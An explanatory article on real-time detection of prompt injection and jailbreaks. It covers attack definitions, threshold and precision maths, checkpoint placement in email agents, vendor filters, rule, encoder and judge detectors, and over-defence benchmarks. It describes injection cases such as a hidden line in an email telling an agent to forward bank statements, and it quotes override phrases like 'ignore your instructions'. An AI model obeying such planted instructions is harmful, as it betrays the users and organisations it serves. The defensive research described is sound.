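# Detecting and blocking prompt injection and jailbreak attempts in real time

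## What prompt injection and jailbreaks are, and what a detector decides

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are two kinds of text-based attack on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model continues a stretch of text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so anyone who controls part of that text has some influence over the output. Companies now put these models inside email clients, recruitment software and help desks, and also run them as agents, which call tools and act over several steps. An agent that obeys a hostile email can do more than give a bad answer, because it may also be able to send mail, move files or spend money. A detector is any component that scores text, an exchange or an action for signs of attack.

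### The attacks and their names

A jailbreak is a prompt in which a user tries to make a model produce something its safeguards forbid. For example, a school might set up a homework tutor to explain methods but not give finished answers, and a pupil might ask it to play an older brother who hands over last year's homework. The pupil is allowed to use the tutor, but not to get finished answers from it.

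Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a party with no authority to give them. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a translation service built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The developer had instructed the model to translate whatever text followed into French. The user typed an instruction to ignore that task and print a joke phrase, and the model printed it. This was prompt injection because the user had authority only to supply text for translation.

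Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads for its user, such as an email, a web page or tool output (the text a tool returns to an agent, often as structured records). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. He doesn't need access to the recruiter's system to do this.

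Riley Goodside posted the translation trick in September 2022, and Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" for it the next day. The term "jailbreaking" caught on among users shortly after ChatGPT's release, according to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection.

People still use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. According to SC Media, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and by 2025 distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection. The two attacks can also overlap, since a user may attempt a jailbreak by passing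 off his own text as the operator's. Buyers of a product said to "detect prompt injection" should therefore ask which attack the seller means.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and careless programs pasted a visitor's input straight into the command, so a visitor could write input that the database would run as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the values separate, so that the database engine never interprets a value as an instruction. In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

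The obstacle is that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from all of it. David C sums this up by saying that under the hood there is only ever "next token". *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the embedding, the list of numbers into which a model first converts each token. A given token gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or a document, so the model has to infer from context which it is handling. Developers do label the parts of a prompt, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its label.

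*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a model keeps the two apart. Each of its 9,160 test items has a task, some data, and a small unrelated question whose answer contains a telltale word. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, the extra question is what a group of crows is called, and the telltale word is "murder". The researchers ran each item twice, once with the question among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the question inside the data, where it should not. Among the items where the word appeared in the first run, the score is the share where it did not appear in the second. A model that treats instructions and data alike scores 0, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1.

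None of the tested models achieved high separation. Rewording the prompts and retraining the models either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but models still read their input as a single sequence of tokens.

ASIDE changes the model's architecture by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, which marks the token as data from the first layer. This modest change made attacks less successful but did not stop them. Across several small open models, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection and from 45% to 36% on a harder one, compared with versions of the same models that already had labels and a prompt identifying which part was data.

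### Why the two attacks need different detectors

A request to transfer funds is routine from a manager but may be catastrophic from a stranger. Ye and colleagues use this comparison to explain why secure systems base decisions on the source of a request. It applies to prompt injection because the words can be identical in both cases.

The 2024 paper by Zverev and colleagues contains a harmless example. They simulated an email client and asked the model only to summarise the user's mail. In one email, Daniel asked the reader to reply with the subject line "Confirm", and the model issued the command to send the reply. Sending it would have been correct if the user had typed Daniel's sentence. A detector can't tell the two cases apart from the sentence alone, so it also needs to know where the sentence came from and what the user asked for. The application can supply both because it fetched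 the email and received the request, even if the model fails to distinguish the email from the request.

Ordinary email is full of requests meant for the person reading it, so a detector that flagged every instruction would flag many harmless messages. An injection detector has to either identify the instructions aimed at the model or check whether the model acts on something its user never asked for.

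In a jailbreak, the instructions come from a user who is entitled to give them, so their source doesn't help a detector identify the attack. The detector must use the request, the model's answer, or both to judge what the user is trying to obtain. People can disagree about that even after reading the prompts. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) collected the statements on each side. The disputed prompts asked the model to fix code that contained security flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had reviewed the government's report at Anthropic's request and held that these were defensive requests of the kind that security staff make every day. Anthropic called the matter a potential narrow jailbreak.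 If experts disagree about such a case, a classifier will learn the judgment of whoever labeled its training data.

So the two detectors take different inputs and fail in different ways. A jailbreak detector that looks for forbidden content will let Daniel's polite sentence through, because the sentence contains none. An injection detector that looks for commands would be useless on the user's own messages, because users are supposed to give commands.

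### Scores, thresholds and four counts

Most detectors return a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, that is higher the more closely an item resembles an attack. The detector flags items that score above a threshold. The score depends on the detector's design and training, but the operator chooses the threshold and can change it quickly.

In an invented example, a detector with its threshold set at 0.8 receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are attacks.

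| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

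Although the first two rates seem good, nearly three in four flags are false because harmless requests outnumber attacks by 49 to 1. Precision depends on the base rate (the share of traffic that consists of attacks) as well as on the detector.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. At 0.95, the same detector might flag 14 attacks and 10 harmless requests. Precision rises to 58% and the FPR falls to about 1%, but the detector misses six attacks instead of two.

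A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The detector in the table classifies 949 of 1,000 requests correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly but catch no attacks.

### Blocking, alerting and the security team's tools

A flag has no effect until something acts on it. An inline check can block a request before it takes effect, but the user has to wait for the verdict, and false positives cause harmless requests to be refused. In the table above, this would happen to 49 people. Alternatively, the system can let the request run, score a copy or a log entry, and alert an analyst afterwards. This avoids the delay and the wrongful refusals, but the analyst has 67 alerts to read, and the 18 real attacks among them may already have succeeded.

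Alerting is still useful because attackers seldom succeed on the first try. David C expects that they will have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack at an early stage. He advises teams to log enough to spot this activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use. A run of failed calls from one account is worth investigating, though a single failure would hardly justify blocking anyone.

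Alerts of this kind usually go to systems that the security team already runs, such as a security information and event management (SIEM) system. A SIEM system collects, correlates and searches security events from across an organisation, so an analyst can compare a detector's flag with, for example, an unusual login on the same account.

A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) system runs response steps automatically. It follows playbooks, which are written or automated sequences of steps, such as suspending an agent's session and opening a ticket. Each playbook covers one kind of incident.

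### One layer among several

Detection is used alongside two other kinds of defence. One trains the model to give its proper instructions priority over anything in the data, and the other limits what an agent may do, regardless of what it has read. David C describes both detection and training as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and he puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model. An employee of the security vendor Sophos, writing in SC Media in 2026, similarly places filters and classifiers in a first line of defence that determined attackers get through. He cites a test of twelve proposed defences in which human testers had a 100% bypass rate.

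Practitioners still call prompt injection unsolved in 2026, for the same reason Willison encountered in 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the vendor Pillar Security, told a conference that models take their input as a single token sequence and have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries within it.

Such warnings suggest more harm than has been recorded. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because teams fight injection hard. That may be so, but the counts would also be low if few attackers had yet made a serious attempt. The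 Sophos author leans towards the second explanation and calls the threat mostly theoretical so far, but he also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. He and OWASP both recommend assuming that an injection will at some point get past the model, and building the surrounding system to restrict in advance what the model can then reach.

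## Where to put the checks

Suppose Priya, who works in a company's accounts department, asks an email agent to find the supplier invoices due this week and draft replies to anyone still waiting for payment. The agent searches her mailbox, opens 20 emails one after another, proposes some actions and writes her a summary. An outsider sent one of those emails and included an instruction, invisible on screen, for the agent to forward the company's bank statements to an outside address.

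A check can sit at five points: before the email reaches the mailbox, on Priya's message, on each email as the agent opens it, on each action the agent proposes, and on the summary as it streams to her screen. The monitoring company Datadog points out that a check's position in an agent's loop determines how much of the conversation it can access and how it can intervene. Early checks can prevent more but have less evidence.

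### Before the email reaches the agent

Mail filters already hold back spam and phishing, and in July 2026 Microsoft extended its business email filter, Defender for Office 365, to cover prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) announced in its monthly security update that the new protection, then in preview, isolates emails containing malicious AI instructions before delivery. According to *MC1422060* (Microsoft, 2026), a notice to administrators, Defender classes these emails as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before any AI workflow processes them. The protection is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence. In September, Microsoft moved the planned general release from early September to early October.

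According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), the filter examines the subject line, the whole message body including hidden text, and any quoted or forwarded messages. It combines a language-model classifier with Defender's existing email signals. It could catch the line in Priya's email that she would never notice. But it runs before she makes her request, so it has to judge the email without knowing what any agent will do with it.

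A false positive at this point also keeps the email from its human reader. According to O365Reports, quarantine holds messages for 15 days by default, then permanently deletes them. Microsoft advises administrators to review their quarantine procedures, report false positives and use an allow list for exceptions.

The filter doesn't cover everything an agent may read. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that shared mailboxes receiving outside email also need the Plan 2 licence, because Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can read any shared mailbox its user can access. Web pages and files from other systems don't pass through a mail filter.

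Microsoft also offers a rule, in preview in July, that keeps all email from external senders out of Copilot's answers. Office 365 IT Pros notes that it works on both old and new mail and doesn't require Plan 2. The rule needs no detector, so it produces no detection errors, but it would make an assistant useless for Priya's task because suppliers' invoices come from external senders.

### The user's message and the tool outputs

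The user's message is the first place to check for a jailbreak. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, a detector called Prompt Shields scans it. If Prompt Shields blocks the message, the model never receives it. The detector has only the message at this stage, not the emails or the model's answer. Priya's request is harmless, so it passes.

The hidden line arrives later, in a tool output. Microsoft lists two places where Prompt Shields can scan for instructions hidden in documents. It can scan the user's input, for documents supplied with the message, and the tool's response. For a tool's response, Foundry scans everything the tool returned before the agent stores it, and stops the agent if it finds an attack.

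A detector here can use more context than the mail filter had, because the application can pass on Priya's request along with the email. It still can't tell whether the model would have followed the line. Blocking the line keeps it from the model but doesn't undo anything the agent did in earlier steps. Stopping the whole agent also means Priya loses its work on the other 19 emails, whereas withholding only the suspicious email would let the agent continue.

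Developers need to confirm that the check covers the tools they use. In April 2026, Microsoft listed eight tools that supported scanning of tool calls and responses, including Azure Functions, SharePoint and a browser. For any other tool, the controls had no effect even if the developer had configured them. Developers could find such gaps by planting a harmless test phrase in each tool's output.

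### Proposed actions and the answer

If the hidden line reaches the model and the model follows it, the next sign of the attack is a proposed action, in this case forwarding the files to the specified address. A check on the action receives the tool's name and arguments, which here include the recipient and the attachments. In Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, Defender allows or blocks each action before it runs (Microsoft, 2026). In Foundry, the agent doesn't execute a flagged call and waits for the user's next message.

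This is the last point where a check can keep the bank statements inside the company. But accountants sometimes forward such files, so here too the detector needs Priya's request as input, and preferably the steps in between.

A check on the answer receives the text the model has written so far. It is well suited to catching a successful jailbreak, because forbidden content may be obvious in the answer even when the prompt looked innocent. It can stop the rest of the answer from reaching the user, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. If Priya's summary listed the invoices correctly but didn't mention the forwarded statements, this check would find nothing wrong.

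The industry hasn't agreed on where to put checks. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) introduced an open specification with five checkpoints: input, model, state, tool execution and output. The state checkpoint is useful for an agent that saves notes, since a malicious instruction saved in one session could affect a later one.

### Who runs the check

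The same checkpoint can belong to different operators, and each has access to different information.

| Where the check runs | What it can receive | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| At the model provider | Everything sent to the model, and the model's internal activations | The user's role in the customer's business, and what the application does with the answer |
| In a cloud content filter | Prompts and answers, and tool traffic where the cloud service supports it | Tools and agents outside that service |
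| In a network gateway or web firewall | Traffic that the customer routes through it | Anything the application fetches over another connection |
| In a library inside the application | Whatever the developer passes to it, including the user's identity | Any part of the program where the developer did not call it |

A web firewall sits between the user's browser and the application. The one in Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* scores each incoming prompt, and the customer can use that score, alone or with other evidence such as the likelihood that the sender is a bot, to block, challenge or log the request. Priya's message passes through the firewall, but the application then fetches her email from the mail server over a second connection and sends it to the model over a third. The firewall inspects only the first connection, so it would miss the hidden line at any score threshold.

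A gateway between the application and the model covers more. The proxy from agentgateway, for example, passes both requests and responses to Microsoft's content filter, whichever company hosts the model. An application normally has to send a tool's output to the model in its next request, and the gateway can scan it then. TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, checks model requests for injections in tool results. It also offers checks before and after each tool call that goes through the gateway. The gateway can't stop a tool call that the application runs internally, although the tool's output may still pass through it on the way to the model.

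A library gives the developer the most freedom. Help Net Security's *Arcjet enables inline defense against prompt injection in production AI systems* reports the launch of one for JavaScript and Python. According to the vendor, applications can use it to inspect prompts, along with the user's identity, session state and the business's own rules, before the model runs. The announcement includes no detection rates. A developer could call such a library exactly where the code receives an email, but would have to remember to do the same for calendar entries, attachments and every tool added later.

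Cloud filters are less work to install, but their settings can interact in unexpected ways. Foundry calls a set of controls a guardrail, and an agent without one inherits its model's. Microsoft warns that a guardrail assigned to the agent fully overrides the model's. A team that had set up jailbreak detection on the model could therefore lose it by giving the agent a new guardrail without that control. Foundry also offers flagging without blocking for models but not for agents, so a team that wanted to observe an agent's detector before letting it block anything would need another way to run it.

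A firewall on Priya's messages would do little to protect her agent from the main danger. The team should first check tool outputs and proposed actions, either through a gateway or inside the application, and use the mail filter to reduce how much reaches those checks.

### How much delay the checks add

Microsoft estimates that Foundry's guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each checkpoint, depending on the length of the text and the number of controls. One delay is hard to notice, but an agent may pass through the same checkpoint many times, and the delays add up.

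If a check takes 100 milliseconds and Priya's agent waits for each of the 20 emails to be checked before opening the next, the checks add 2 seconds. Adding an equally long check to each call that opens an email would bring the delay to 4 seconds. If the agent fetched all 20 emails together, the detector could check them in parallel, and the agent would wait only about 100 milliseconds, provided the detector had enough capacity.

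A check can also run while the model is generating. Suppose the model needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first word and the check on Priya's message needs 100. If both start together, the verdict arrives first and the check adds no delay. The application must hold back the output until the verdict arrives. Holding back tool calls is even more important, because otherwise the agent could send an email before the detector flags the request.

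The same method works for tool outputs, but recovery is more complicated. By the time the check finishes, the model may have read a hostile email and started planning based on it. The application then has to discard everything the model produced since reading the email and resume from the step before, which wastes computation.

### Holding back or releasing streamed text

Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter on the answer must either hold text back until it has checked it or check it after letting it through. As of April 2026, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock offered both options and held text back by default.

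Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes Azure's default mode, in which the service collects part of the answer in a buffer, checks it and then releases it, so the user receives the answer in bursts. With the Asynchronous Filter, the user receives each token immediately while the filter works in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is about 170 words of English, enough that it could include much of a dangerous instruction. Microsoft advises developers who choose this mode to have the application redact text already on the screen. In either mode, the customer pays for the tokens generated before the filter stopped the answer.

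Bedrock works in much the same way. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if it finds a problem. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as personal details. AWS says the synchronous mode is more accurate because the scan finishes before the user receives the chunk, but scanning earlier doesn't mean that the detector makes fewer mistakes.

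Microsoft suggests asynchronous filtering for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, and its default filtering mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Redaction only helps if a person is reading the screen. When another program acts on the answer as it arrives, the filter's signal may come after the damage is done, so the application should wait for the complete verdict.

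### Long documents

Many small classifiers accept only a limited amount of text at a time, often 512 tokens, which is a page or less. A supplier's contract can be far longer, and if the software cuts off the excess, an instruction on the last page gets no score. Developers therefore split long texts into windows and score each one. The windows should overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the edge of one window appears whole in the next. A 5,000-token document needs 13 windows if each is 512 tokens long and starts 384 tokens after the previous one.

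The application then has to turn 13 scores into one decision. It usually takes the highest score, so that a single suspicious window is enough to flag the document. Averaging the scores would hide a short attack. If one window scores 0.95 and the other twelve each score 0.05, the average is only about 0.12.

But each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and the windows are independent, the chance that it flags at least one window in a harmless document of n windows is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 1% for a one-window email, about 12% for the 13-window document and about 40% for one with 50 windows. Real windows from the same document overlap and share a subject, so the increase will usually be smaller, but long documents will still cause more false alarms than short ones.

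To bring the false-positive rate for 13 independent windows back to 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of harmless windows. That would require a higher threshold, so the detector would miss more attacks. An alternative is a cascade, in which a fast detector scores every window and passes only the suspicious ones, with some surrounding text, to a slower, more accurate detector. The second detector then delays only documents with a suspicious window.

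Whichever method a team chooses, it should measure false alarms per document as well as per window. It should test on records from its own tools, because their format can also affect the false alarm rate.

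## Detecting attacks from the text: rules, trained classifiers and model judges

A check on a user's message, an email or a tool output has to turn the text into a score. It can use rules that match known signs of attack, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that reads the text and gives a verdict.

### Rules

A rule-based detector first normalises the text so that variant spellings of the same word become identical. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains several versions of many letters, such as the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting. The detector converts these to plain letters, lowercases everything and reduces repeated spaces to one. It can also decode any encoded passage and check the result.

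Next, the detector extracts any text that a person would not see and records that it was hidden. Some Unicode characters display nothing, and the formatting of an email can make a sentence invisible. In the email to Priya, the accounts employee, that record would be useful evidence, because a supplier has little reason to hide a sentence in an invoice. But a rule that flagged everything hidden would flag a lot of ordinary mail, because newsletters often contain hidden text that supplies the preview line in an inbox, and Persian spelling uses an invisible character. The detector should work on a copy, since removing invisible characters from the original can damage it.

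A rule-based detector looks for known patterns, such as variants of "ignore your instructions". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) scored prompts for attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, imitate the system prompt, redefine the model's role or disguise the text. A detector can add up such signs to get a score, and an analyst can look up which rule produced a flag.

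Pattern matching takes less than a millisecond and needs no network call, according to *The best tools to detect and block prompt injection in production*, a guide from Arcjet, which sells a competing product. But it misses attacks worded to avoid known attack phrases, such as a polite request to send the latest bank statements to "our auditor". It can also flag harmless text that contains those phrases, such as a security bulletin that quotes an attack.

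### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text are associated with attacks. The simplest kind counts words. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) uses one as its main text detector. It gives a learned weight to each of up to 30,000 words and two-word phrases, then adds up the weights of those that appear in the text. It runs quickly on an ordinary computer but takes almost no account of how the words relate to one another.

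An encoder does take account of this. It is a language model that reads a passage and represents it as numbers instead of continuing it. A widely used example is Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in April 2025 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chat models usually have billions. Both versions start from encoders that Microsoft had published, and they produce a score in four steps:

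1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, up to a limit of 512.
2. The encoder converts each token into an embedding and passes the embeddings through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's numbers according to the other tokens, so "ignore" ends up with different numbers in "ignore this warning" and "ignore your rules".
3. A final layer produces two raw scores, b for benign and m for malicious.
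4. A formula turns these into a number between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − b)). If m is 3 and b is −1, p is about 0.98.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation gives examples in which "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an explicit order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten texts with that score are attacks.

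The labelled data determine what a classifier learns to treat as an attack. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the harmless examples came from web text and ordinary prompts and instructions, and the malicious ones from public collections of injections and jailbreaks. Meta added synthetic injections and attacks that its testers had used against earlier versions. It also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Besides rewarding correct labels, Meta's loss penalises raw scores that become too extreme on harmless prompts, as measured by their energy, −log(e^b + e^m), where b and m are the raw scores for benign and malicious. The penalty is meant to keep the model from fitting its harmless training examples so closely that it misjudges unfamiliar ones.

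Meta credits this change with a large improvement. On its private benchmark of English jailbreaks, the share of attacks caught at a 1% FPR rose from 21.2% with the first Prompt Guard to 88.7% with the smaller new model and 97.5% with the larger one. The AUC (the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless text) rose only from 0.987 for the first model to 0.998 for the larger new one, so a buyer who compared AUCs alone would have thought them nearly equal. Groq, which hosts the model, repeats Meta's figures on its product page, but this isn't independent confirmation.

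Prompt Guard 2 also defines attacks narrowly, labelling a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the first version's separate label for injections that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it found the label too broad to be useful. The effect shows in tests by Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, which counted any instruction that diverts the model from its task as an attack. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the harmless tool outputs, but it missed between 70% and 100% of the injected ones, depending on the subject area. It may well miss the polite request for bank statements even if it catches crude overrides.

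### Model judges

A judge is a language model that receives the suspect text with a question, such as whether the text tries to redirect the assistant. If the developer can read the model's token probabilities, the score can be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78.

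Alternatively, the developer can ask the judge to write a probability. Hashmi and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which also returned a short reason. Many texts can receive the same written probability, so lowering the threshold slightly may flag many more texts at once. The researchers had to set the threshold just above such ties to stay within their limit on false positives.

Judges need no training examples, but their accuracy varies greatly. At its default threshold, gpt-4.1-mini caught about 75% of 1,272 injections aimed at agents and flagged only 1.5% of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) asked the much smaller Mistral-7B whether texts contained injected instructions, and it answered yes for 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. A test on attacks alone would miss this problem, because a judge that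 flags nearly everything will also catch most attacks.

The judge has to read the hostile text, which may redirect the judge too. The application should accept only a verdict in the expected form and treat any other output as a failed check. Developers can also use judges to check an agent's proposed tool calls, but this requires different evidence.

| Method | Typical size | Time per check | Usual errors |
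|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A list of patterns | Under 1 ms, by Arcjet's estimate | Misses reworded attacks; flags quotations of attacks |
| Encoder | 22 to 86 million parameters for Prompt Guard 2 | 19 to 92 ms for 512 tokens, by Meta's measurements | Misses attacks unlike its training data; flags harmless text with suspicious words |
| Model judge | One billion parameters or more | 0.7 to 1.6 seconds for small models in tests by Liu and colleagues | Varies with the model and question; hostile text can redirect it |

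Rules cost almost nothing to run, and encoders are also cheap. LLM Reference's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens on Groq, so checking a million emails of 2,500 characters each would cost about $25. Arcjet calculates that the prompt-attack check in Amazon's Bedrock would cost about $240 for the same volume. A judge needs a full language-model call for every text, so it makes most sense as the second stage of a cascade.

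Akinrele and Gowda compared rules, word-count models and encoders. Encoders did best overall, but none was best in every case, and a word-count model remained competitive on a benchmark with harmless prompts that were hard to classify. Adding the rule-based signals to an encoder improved results slightly in some settings.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Attackers often write "ignore", so the word appears much more often in attack data than in ordinary prompts. A classifier can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of attack. It then flags a programmer who asks whether he can ignore a warning in his code. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defence and introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure it.

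The researchers first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and, separately, in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The final set has 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Because all the prompts are harmless, any that a detector flags is a false positive.

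Li and Liu tested detectors on NotInject, on other harmless prompts and on attacks. The rates below follow from the accuracies they report.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 (Meta) | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 as a judge | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
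| GPT-4o as a judge | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |

PIGuard, introduced as InjecGuard, is an encoder about the same size as the larger Prompt Guard model. Li and Liu first trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the model must have wrongly learned to associate any token it flagged with attacks. To correct this, they had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around random combinations of these tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the model from scratch.

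This raised accuracy on NotInject from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. Training had to start again from scratch, because continuing to train the existing model with the new texts brought accuracy on NotInject to only 68%. An established method for discouraging a model from relying on individual words gave almost the same accuracy on NotInject, but the model then caught only 66% of attacks.

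PIGuard took 15 milliseconds per text in these tests, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o through OpenAI's service in 2024. But its gain on NotInject may be larger than it would be with real users. Although Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject itself, the same model wrote both the test prompts and the new training texts, following the same instructions. PIGuard also flagged about one in seven of the other harmless prompts, which is far too many for a detector that blocks people.

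### Why raising the threshold isn't enough

An operator who gets too many false positives might raise the detection threshold. Hashmi and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with their word-count detector for email agents. They took attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to manipulate an email assistant, and from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections. A detector trained on both wrongly flagged 65.2% of the prompts in NotInject.

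Raising the threshold after training cut the false positive rate on NotInject to about 5%, but only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks still scored above it, because the scores of attacks and hard negatives (harmless items that resemble attacks) overlap.

Suppose a detector scores 10 attacks and 20 harmless emails that contain suspicious words. The attacks score 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 and lower, and the two highest-scoring harmless emails score 0.95 and 0.90. To flag only one harmless email in 20, or 5%, the operator has to set the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95. At 0.91, the detector catches three attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the fourth attack, at 0.88, would also flag the harmless email at 0.90, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks the messages.

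If the scores of attacks and benign inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the share of attacks caught at a 5% FPR is Φ(d − 1.645). The distance between the two averages in standard deviations is d, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A catch rate of 36.9% corresponds to a d of about 1.3. Increasing d requires a better detector, and one with a d of 3 would catch 91%.

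The 36.9% figure may overstate the harm from moving the threshold. The paper attributes it to the "LLMail detector", and a detector trained on LLMail alone had an AUC of only 0.572 on BIPIA, where 0.5 is chance. If that was the detector used, it would have performed poorly on BIPIA at any threshold.

Training on hard negatives, which are harmless examples with suspicious words, worked much better. After Hashmi and colleagues added part of NotInject to the training set, the detector flagged 0.6% of the NotInject prompts they had held back. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, fell only from 0.770 to 0.730 on BIPIA. Hard negatives push the classifier to use evidence other than suspicious words, which separates the scores of harmless prompts from those of attacks.

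The held-back prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so this result too may not carry over to real mail. Hashmi and colleagues built a wider system around the detector. Technical instructions made up 30% of a sample of that system's false alarms on NotInject, and discussion of security or computing platforms made up 26%. A company could also collect harmless messages of these kinds from its own traffic, train on some and keep the rest for testing.

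Training on hard negatives doesn't remove the trade-off, however. The wider system also trained on them, but at a strict threshold it caught only 2.3% of the 1,272 agent injections while flagging 2% of NotInject. A version tuned for human review caught all the injections but flagged 28% of NotInject.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

A detector trained on last year's attacks may fail when attackers change their wording. DataSentinel, from Liu and colleagues, addresses this by training against a simulated attacker. It builds on an older method called known-answer detection, which uses a language model's vulnerability to injection to detect attacks. The defender gives a separate detection model a random key, such as seven letters, and instructs it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. The model repeats the key if the text is clean but may follow an injection instead,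 so a missing key indicates an attack.

An ordinary model doesn't always follow the injection, so the method misses some attacks. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to redirect. Let ℓ measure how much the output differs from the key. Training reduces the average ℓ on clean texts minus the average ℓ on contaminated ones, so that the model repeats the key after clean text but not after an injection.

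Training takes three rounds. In each round, a program first revises the injections so that they get past the current detector but still redirect the application's own model. The detector then trains on the revised injections. The whole process took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $0.90 to rent.

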